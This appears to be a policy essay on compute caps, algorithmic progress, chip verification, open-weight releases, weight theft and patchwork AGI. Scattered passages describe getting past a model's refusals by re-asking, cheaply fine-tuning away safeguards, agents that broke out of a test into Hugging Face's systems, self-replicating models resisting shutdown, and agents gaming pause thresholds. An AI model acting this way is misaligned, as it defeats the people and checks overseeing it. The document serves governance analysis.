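How long a compute cap stays effective depends mainly on how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Barnett's 2026 study gives estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. A government has years to adjust its cap if the rate is threefold, but at 60-fold the cap could be obsolete before its first review.

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The 60-fold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it identified the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and measured how fast the required compute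 fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average across the scores gave 57-fold a year, and the median gave 16-fold.

The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while MIRI's also counts gains from post-training, including the training that teaches models to reason before they answer. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency a year. But the newer model writes out much more reasoning and needs more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

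The data are also thin, because most leading companies don't disclose their training compute. MIRI's results imply a 30,000-fold gain a year at one score on the index but only a twofold gain at another. A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the high figures. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but their own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold gain on the same measure.

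Other estimates fall between the extremes. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a gain of about sixfold a year. A direct comparison of models in the same paper gives anything from twofold to 400-fold, but its authors consider that method unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is the lowest, at 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

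Gundlach's figure is so low partly because it leaves out better data, which may account for most of the efficiency gains. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer model's methods a million times as efficient. The two designs differ far too little to explain that. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models for training. DistilBERT, an early model made by distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

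For a cap, the most important distinction is between matching an existing model and building a more capable one. MIRI's study measures how quickly others can match an ability that some model already has. Once such a model exists, developers can train smaller models on its outputs, and everyone knows the ability is achievable. But if a universal cap prevents anyone from building the dangerous model, nobody can copy it. A figure like 60-fold therefore applies best to a dangerous model that somebody has already built, perhaps in a country outside the agreement. For a model that has never existed, something between threefold and tenfold seems more plausible.

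### How long a cap lasts

By the earlier formula, Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would last log(1,000) ÷ log *g* years if the first dangerous model needed 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. Here *g* is the yearly improvement in methods, and the 10²⁷ figure is purely an assumption.

A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would still need a monitored facility under the plan. The table therefore also shows when 16 H100s, the largest cluster the plan leaves unmonitored, could train the model within a year, and when a single H100 could. The dates are again based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

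| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Years until under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 14.7 | 18.1 | 24.0 |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 6.3 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
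| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The rate of progress matters much more than the level of the cap. Tightening the cap tenfold adds 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, but only about seven months if they improve 60-fold. Overestimating the computing power a dangerous model needs by a factor of ten shortens the delay by the same amount. If the model needs only 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, the cap lasts 4.2 years at threefold, two years at tenfold and just over one year at 60-fold. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that 10²⁷ may be too high for some of the nearest dangers.

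A government could keep lowering the cap as methods improve, but not indefinitely. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, the cap would have to start falling after three years and would reach 10²² FLOP after five. One H100 can do a run of that size in nine and a half months, so enforcing the cap would mean supervising individual chips in universities, hospitals and small businesses. Barnett expects control through computing power to become infeasible around when a single consumer chip is enough to train dangerous AI.

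### Whether a cap also slows the methods

The table is based on research continuing at its old pace under the cap. A cap could last longer than the table shows if researchers need large training runs to find better methods.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same result. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two, and all of them together by a factor of less than ten.

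Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the older LSTM at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, its advantage is 352-fold. Developers also learned to balance model size against the amount of training data, which reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

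If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from a few whose benefits grew with compute. The compute used for notable models rose about fourfold a year, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased every year even if nobody improved the transformer. A cap on training compute would stop that growth and make new methods of this kind harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms bring no gain beyond what the available training compute can exploit. In that case, a cap would keep limiting AI capabilities for as long as governments enforced it.

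There are good reasons to doubt that a cap is so robust. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result extrapolates their trends across several orders of magnitude. The 2024 study looked for the same kind of effect in its own data and found it was small. Epoch AI's Ho notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

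The history of the transformer is more worrying than the average rate of progress, because it shows that a single invention can bring a large gain. If another invention brought a 352-fold gain, it would immediately cut the gap between 10²⁷ and 10²⁴ from a thousandfold to less than threefold. A cap might therefore last more than a decade or fail within months of a single publication, and the smooth decline in the table doesn't represent either case.

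Inventing the transformer took very little compute. According to Barnett's 2025 catalogue of 36 innovations, all the experiments in the original paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in under two hours. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100s. A quarter took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Testing these at scale, however, can require many chips for a short time.

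Barnett's figures cover only the published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and later checks that an idea still helps in a large model, so they make research under a cap look easier than it would be. The computing power that innovations require is also rising. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP (excluding innovations that need almost none) and about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers who are short of chips would waste fewer of them and would look for methods that suit small models, and such methods undermine a cap.

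*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some advances work at any scale, and concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not be enough to stop progress. It cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips. DeepSeek could learn from larger American models, so its success is weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody were allowed to build larger models. A cap would probably slow the improvement of methods, which makes the longer lifetimes in the table more credible, but ideas from small experiments would continue to make the cap less effective.

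### A method that learns like the brain

All these estimates concern improvements to language models and similar models. A small minority of AI safety researchers think superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI that learns roughly as the human brain does and needs very little computing power.

Their main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and on this view all of them learn in much the same way. The human genome is too small to contain detailed instructions for every skill, yet a single brain design, hardly changed since the Stone Age, has produced farming, science and space travel. They conclude that there must be a fairly compact learning method that nobody has yet worked out. Once somebody does, they argue, anyone could train human-level AI from scratch on something like a gaming computer, with a thousandth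 of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. The last steps from an obscure laboratory curiosity to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research and less than two years.

If this is right, tens of thousands of people could build superintelligence, and a cap on training runs would not restrict them. The research would consist of toy models and public papers that seemed irrelevant to AGI until very late. A cap on large runs might even bring the discovery forward by pushing talented people from language models to the search for alternatives.

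Critics reject several steps of the argument. The brain may be much messier than the theory requires, with important parts of its learning method spread over many specialised structures. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without finding a compact algorithm. Several rival designs for language models have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gain comes from scale. The hardware estimate is also doubtful, because the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card.

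The argument also assumes that language models can't get far beyond existing human knowledge, because they learn mainly by imitating human text. But developers also reward models for solutions that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and this training could teach them things no human has written down. Language models may reach superintelligence before anyone understands the cortex. They might also discover the method that needs less computing power, in which case controls on today's AI research would affect when that method appears.

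A less extreme possibility, that a training method could learn as efficiently as a person, deserves more weight. One rough estimate puts the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A training run of that size would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 H100s could complete it in about eighteen months. The brain proves that such efficiency is physically possible, but not that anyone is close to achieving it. Nobody can estimate when it might happen, so a government can't plan around a date. But a policy that relies entirely on counting chips would provide no defence if it did happen.

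### Limits on research

If a cap on computing power becomes less effective over time, other measures are needed to slow that decline. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues propose a research ban that would cover, for example, work on training a model across many separate sites. Interviews with researchers, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work would help enforce it.

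Such a ban would have to cover many kinds of work. The innovations in Barnett's catalogue include new network designs, better training procedures, faster arithmetic, ways of splitting text into tokens and rules for choosing the size of a model. If Ho is right about data, the ban would also have to restrict the filtering of training text and the production of synthetic examples, which is now an industry of its own. One supplier of training data, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. The ban would also have to limit post-training methods, or developers would use them to improve their existing models.

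Stricter control of research would also hold back useful science. Researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, and related models now help biologists predict protein structures. A 2016 ban on work toward more general AI would probably not have covered the transformer, and a ban broad enough to cover it would have stopped useful work in other fields. More efficient methods also make AI cheaper and save electricity. In his 2025 paper, Barnett accepts that limits would delay the benefits of AI along with the dangers, but considers the added safety worth some delay. To guard against a brain-like method, a government would also have to restrict parts of neuroscience, which would hold back some medical progress. Hardly any government would do that because of a possibility most experts doubt.

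Enforcement would be uneven. Only a few people can currently advance frontier AI research, and inspectors could talk to most of them regularly. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and an inspector can't easily tell whether someone has stopped thinking about a problem. A state that keeps foreigners out of its military data centres would probably also keep them out of a classified research programme, and its rivals would worry that it had such a programme even if it didn't.

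A narrower ban seems more realistic. It could cover pretraining and post-training research at frontier companies, large experiments anywhere, and distributed training, while exempting specialised applications and small academic projects. Barnett's catalogue suggests that about half of past innovations would have been possible on hardware that such a ban would not restrict. The ban would still stop the best-funded teams from doing this research and prevent the large-scale testing that turns a promising idea into a better frontier model.

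Judged by the four questions, a cap on training compute would delay dangerous AI built with little computing power but not prevent it. Building the dangerous model requires a run above the cap only until methods improve enough. The cap applies to everyone, but the number of people who could build the model without breaking it grows from none to anyone with a few chips. If the model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train with current methods and efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, this takes three to six years for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A narrow ban on research could lengthen the delay, though the cap would have no effect against a method as efficient as the brain. To prevent this route, governments would also have to stop small experiments, which would do harm to science that few would accept.

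### Training a large model in secret

A large covert project needs many chips and skilled people, a lot of electricity, and space to house it all. Finishing a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year takes about 80,000 H100s, which would cost $2.5 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give. Not counting cooling, the chips would draw 56 megawatts, about as much as 45,000 American homes. Terrorist groups and most companies could not manage this, but quite a few states could.

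Few factories make advanced chips and few people can train a frontier model, so rivals may notice when chips or experts go missing. A hidden chip factory is unlikely, since new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. Satellite images, power connections and purchase records can all reveal an undeclared data centre to inspectors.

Chips that have already left the factory are a greater problem. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which the co-founder of a technology company faced charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, equal to the cost of the whole project above. The case shows that smuggling can reach the necessary scale and that the authorities can discover it. Legal sales also spread chips, and the number in smaller countries is growing quickly.

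The number of chips that inspectors cannot account for matters more than the percentage. If the world had ten million H100s and governments could account for 99% of them, the remaining 1% would still be 100,000 chips, more than enough for a dangerous training run. Some of the missing chips might belong to governments that signed the agreement. States that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and they may refuse to let inspectors count the chips at sensitive military sites.

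Better methods also help covert projects. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, after two years the same model needs only 800 chips. These would cost about $25 million and draw little more than half a megawatt, so the project would fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors who could reliably find the original project would probably miss this one. A cap that is meant to be verifiable therefore depends on limits on research almost as much as a cap that everybody is sure to obey.

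Distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, makes a large run less dependent on a large building, but it doesn't reduce the total number of chips. The 80,000 H100s would occupy 5,000 sites if split into clusters of 16. Each site would have staff, deliveries and data traffic, and somebody would probably reveal the project. Smaller runs need far fewer sites, so the danger grows as better methods reduce the computing power required. Both frontier companies and small groups continue to publish research on distributed training, and one group has already pretrained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size or having intelligence agencies search for such projects. Each measure would intrude further on ordinary users.

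### What inspectors would have to verify

Lifland divides an audit into two tasks, confirming that the visible chips are being used as their owner says and confirming that there are no others. The second task matters for nearly every control, including a waiting period.

Visible chips would ideally be monitored by a device that can distinguish training from inference without exposing the owner's data. Barnett says existing designs are prototypes at most and would have to withstand attack by a state. He also wants new chips to report their location constantly and stop working if they can't. Until such devices are reliable, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors inside the data centres. As a last resort, countries could switch their chips off and let rivals check that they stay off. This would be the most convincing proof of compliance, but it would also stop those machines from running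 existing AI, a use the agreement is supposed to protect.

Nuclear arms control offers some encouragement. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other's inspectors despite deep distrust. Like missiles, chips are expensive, can be made by only a few suppliers, and are hard to hide in large numbers. But chips also have ordinary commercial uses. A data centre may train a forbidden model and answer harmless questions on the same day, so inspectors have to monitor its use as well as its existence.

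Late detection is also harder to remedy with AI models than with missiles. If inspectors discover an illegal missile a year late, its owner can still destroy it in front of them. But a finished model may already have been copied, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors therefore need to detect a covert training run before it ends, and governments then need enough time to respond.

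*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how the time a cheating country needs to catch up could shrink during a pause. In its example, two countries stop improving their models while the leader is six months ahead, but their stocks of chips continue to double every six months. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it cheated after two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. As this time shrinks, the two sides must monitor each other more closely to deter cheating. Once it falls below 6.9 months, the burden of adequate monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits for at least one of them.

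That happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. An equally well-equipped follower would be more dangerous because it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

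The dates are illustrative, because Gan had to assume what each government would gain and lose. He also leaves out the risk that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal military secrets, a risk that has made arms control rare in the past. The mechanism is still convincing. The window shrinks because chips keep accumulating, so an agreement that also limited the production of new chips would last longer. Without such a limit or much cheaper monitoring, it is hard to see how the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A could hold.

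Covert development is the easier of the two scenarios to prevent for now, judged by the four-question test. It requires a very large training run, which cannot be done with today's methods without tens of thousands of chips. A cap in one country would only move the project abroad. An international cap would apply to every country but could be enforced only on chips that inspectors can find, so a state with military sites closed to inspectors is the most likely to escape it. If the United States and China began tracking chips soon and opened their data centres to each other, they could probably prevent a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP for a few years. After that, these measures would increasingly delay covert development rather than prevent it, because better methods would allow smaller projects that are harder to find.

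## Danger from models that already exist

An existing model can become dangerous without a new frontier training run. Somebody may publish or steal its weights, then train it a little further, let it reason for longer or connect it to other systems until it can do serious harm. A limit on training comes too late to prevent this because the weights already exist. It still affects which models will exist next year, but it can't reduce the danger below that of the models people have already copied.

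### Controlling a finished model

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough for a leading open model's one terabyte of weights and some working space. That is also the largest cluster that the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility. Such a cluster would need about five years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but its owner could run a leading open model on the first day. Scher and colleagues accept this because they regard current models as safe and want people to keep using them. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, people could still run it unobserved in a great many places under the agreement.

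Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to control inference. Barnett writes that monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, the government would have to supervise even small clusters. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training the model would cost far less.

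The owner of a dangerous model can delete it but can't prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. During training, developers save many checkpoints, intermediate versions from which they can resume. Even a tamper-proof log of the run would not prove that no copies remain, since someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, for instance by measuring the electrical activity of the chips. The developer is in the best position to do this and may want to keep a secret copy. If surveillance begins only when tests reveal the danger, a thief may already have stolen the weights.

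Control is strongest before training ends, because inspectors can still stop the project by switching off a large number of chips in a known building, and the unfinished model may not yet have the dangerous ability. Once a model exists, it is hard to prove that every copy has been deleted. This matters most between states that distrust each other. Within one country, an order to delete a model would still reduce the number of people able to misuse it, even if nobody could be sure that every copy was gone.

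### Openly released weights

A company can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, but no government could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

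How soon people can download a model with a given ability depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for hacking than for general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

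| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Whole attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

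The longer estimates deserve more weight, because developers can train a model on public questions, and long attacks are closer to real use. All the estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, though companies have often used a model internally before then. Still, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up in hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

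If downloadable models continue to trail the frontier by four to seven months, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra will appear between January and April 2027, about when SB 27's limits on research would begin. It could take longer, since AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will repeat the latest large jumps in hacking ability. The hardware needed to run a model that capable would then fall too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's abilities within a year of its release.

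A training cap has no effect on weights that people already have. It could block future open models only if it bound the developers who publish them, the best of whom are Chinese. Requiring approval before release targets the right step, but the requirement has to cover every developer able to build such a model, and a single publication defeats it permanently. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models does not yet cover open ones.

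TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy with three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open model. A model that matches or exceeds that one needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. At the top tier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is far enough below the company's red lines. DeepSeek also tests models without the safeguards of its online service, the way someone who downloaded them could run them.

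This is a serious policy for a company known for its open models. But the lowest tier depends on what others have already published, so once any developer releases a dangerous model, DeepSeek may release a slightly weaker one. That is defensible because the weaker model adds little new danger, but it lets the least careful developer determine how dangerous a model DeepSeek may release.

### The case for open release

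The dispute over open weights intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese open model Kimi K3 approached the capabilities of the leading American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models.

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices. The signatories say the resulting competition lowers costs and keeps AI from concentrating in a few hands. They also expect better security, because many outsiders can find and repair an open model's flaws, and because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Relying on a few closed models, they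 say, would create single points of failure.

Some of the arguments for open models have support from outside the industry. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open model without sending data to anyone, and that the supplier can't alter or discontinue it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

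The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. In his reply, Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei opposes banning open models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and admits that the tests would have to be global to work.

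Hacking may favour attackers for a similar reason. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week.

Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, and most of the benefits described in the letter come from models well below the danger level. For a model near that level, a wrongful release is a worse mistake than a wrongful delay, because the developer can't undo it. During a wrongful delay, users lose some months and a few companies keep their advantage for longer, but the developer can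 still release the model at any time. This is a good reason to test models near the danger level before release, but a poor reason to restrict less capable ones.

### Theft and distillation

Theft of a model's weights can have the same result against the developer's wishes. In a report for the RAND Corporation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels for model weights. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers working for a state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3.

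The ratings come from anonymous sources, and Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats states that use previously unknown flaws as outside the scope of its present safeguards, and says that no frontier developer has adequate security against them. This admission is better evidence than the leaked ratings because Anthropic has an incentive to make its security look good.

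None of the limits on training or research prevents theft of a finished model. A waiting period may even help the thief, who can use the model immediately while its owner has to wait. Refusing to approve internal use does not make the weights harder to steal. Only a security standard, which the developer has to meet before training starts, addresses theft.

Instead of stealing a rival model's weights, a developer can also use distillation, which needs only the model's answers to a very large number of requests. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies say six China-based companies distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. A company can prevent distillation of its best model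 by using it only internally, but the model could still be stolen.

### Further training of a released model

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further to remove safeguards or add skills. Removing safeguards takes very little computing power. Suppose someone takes a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains it on 10 million tokens of examples in which it obeys harmful requests. By the formula for training compute, this takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 16 minutes on 16 H100s. Often no retraining is needed. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

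Adding a dangerous skill is harder. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). The researchers rewarded one version, which had access to a web browser, for solving tasks related to creating biological threats, and another for solving hacking challenges. Both remained weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level for biology.

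The experiment was a demanding test, because few attackers know as much about post-training as OpenAI does. But it shows only what the methods of 2025 could get out of those weights. As methods improve, a model that was safe to publish one year may not be safe the next, and the developer can't withdraw weights it has already published.

A cap on post-training would delay large modifications to existing models but hardly affect cheap ones. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²³ FLOP would stop a company from giving an old model a very large amount of extra training. But the $10,000 that DeepSeek reportedly spent on fine-tuning its V3 model buys about 5,000 hours on an H100 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Enforcement is also weaker than for their main cap, because sixteen hidden H100s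 could reach 10²³ FLOP in six months.

### Longer inference

A model may also become dangerous without further training if its user lets it work for longer. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens to attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company. Using all of them would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at about two operations per parameter. Scher and colleagues' threshold for monitoring a training run is 500 times that. At advertised prices, the attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

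More tokens don't help indefinitely. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then got no further. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. If it lacked the skill, no number of extra tokens would have been enough.

Rules on use work better the more computing power the dangerous task needs. Barnett notes that if a model is dangerous only when it runs a very large amount of inference, its user needs a big cluster, which inspectors may already be watching. Running thousands of copies of a model to do AI research would require such a cluster. Aguirre's limit on running AI systems, equal to the full speed of 100,000 chips, targets activity on that scale. It would not affect a hacker with 16 chips, against whom the available defences are mostly ordinary ones, such as faster security updates.

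### Models that could maintain themselves

Some future models may be able to keep themselves running without human help, which is called autonomous replication and adaptation. They would have to obtain chips, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when somebody tried to shut them down. Barnett observes that such a model could spread widely and still be harmless if it could not do large-scale damage. A model that could do such damage would be extremely hard to stop. He cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but even these measures might fail because some data centres have shielding.

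The attack on Hugging Face described in *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) shows that agents can get out of a test and into another company's systems, but surviving there would take further abilities. They would also need money to keep running. If one copy needs 16 H100s at $2 an hour each, it costs $768 a day to run, and a thousand copies cost $768,000. A model that couldn't earn or steal this much would stay rare, though a smaller one that ran on consumer hardware could spread much further.

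A training cap prevents a model from spreading copies of itself only if it stops the first model capable of this from being built. Once a copy has escaped, laws that bind developers don't constrain the model making further copies. Cloud companies could still check who rents their chips and cut off customers they can't identify, which would slow the spread wherever they did so. Security inside the developer's own data centre applies before a copy escapes, and probably matters more.

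### General ability without a single training run

All the variants so far involve a particular model that somebody could in principle have refused to train. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a case without such a model. They argue that AGI may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself, and call this patchwork AGI.

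The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI agents. One agent is good at searching and another at reading documents or running code, partly because developers give them different tools. Businesses also encourage specialisation, because they rarely pay for the best general model when a cheaper specialist will do. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents find and use one another's skills. For example, an agent writing a financial report can have a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then combine the results. If a network like this comes to cover nearly all intellectual work, it will have general ability even though no single agent in it does.

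The change might be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better system for distributing tasks. Either way, there would be no training run to inspect and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues would look for it by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but their individual members can't. They would also watch for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily with one another.

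Their first premise is weaker now than when they wrote. At that time, most models could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours, and no single agent came close to the full range of human skills. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar environments make it more likely that a single model will become general without a network being needed, although it scored 41.4% on ordinary office processes, so specialists could still be useful. Networks also lose reliability at each handover. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, a task with ten handovers succeeds about 60% of the time, unless the agents check one another's work.

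General ability is also not the same as danger. A large company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, but it isn't usually called a superintelligence. The usual argument for loss of control requires a system that pursues a goal and resists correction, and it isn't obvious that a market of agents has any goal. Tomašev and colleagues answer that a group can act as a unit, with aims that differ from its members'. They also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, so agents can cause harm even without acting as a unit. They concede that the idea becomes trivial if people supply the missing skills, and would count a network of people and agents only if the agents set the objectives.

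The patchwork of agents seems less likely to become the first AGI than to fail in ways nobody designed. Regulators face much the same problem in either case, because a network of safe agents can still be unsafe. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the same gap between checking each agent and establishing that the whole system is safe.

Rules on training do little to prevent a network of AI agents from becoming dangerous. A cap on training limits how capable future models can be, but not how many agents people run, which tools the agents have or how well they work together. The network may also consist entirely of models that are already in use. A waiting period or a cap on research compute applies to developers, while the people running the agents may mostly be the developers' customers.

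Rules on use could reach it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a controlled market, with several layers of protection:

- Every agent would carry an identity that it can't forge, tied to a verified legal owner. Agents created by other agents would need one too.
- Channels to the outside world would pass through checkpoints, and a person would approve consequential actions.
- Automatic circuit breakers would respond to warning signs, such as a surge in transactions or one group's accumulation of computing power. They could raise costs for particular agents, slow them down or pause all non-essential activity.
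- No agent, owner or group could gather an outsized share of the market's computing power.
- The law would hold a group of agents responsible as a unit, much as it holds a company liable for what its employees do.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that most of these measures are still undeveloped. The checkpoints make the agents less useful as well as less dangerous, and a busy network could overwhelm the people who approve its actions. Agents may learn to stay just below a threshold that triggers a pause, so the triggers would have to be secret and change over time. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, which favours careless competitors unless customers will pay more for a certified agent. Whoever runs the market's central controls would hold a great deal of power, which a company, a government or the network itself might capture.

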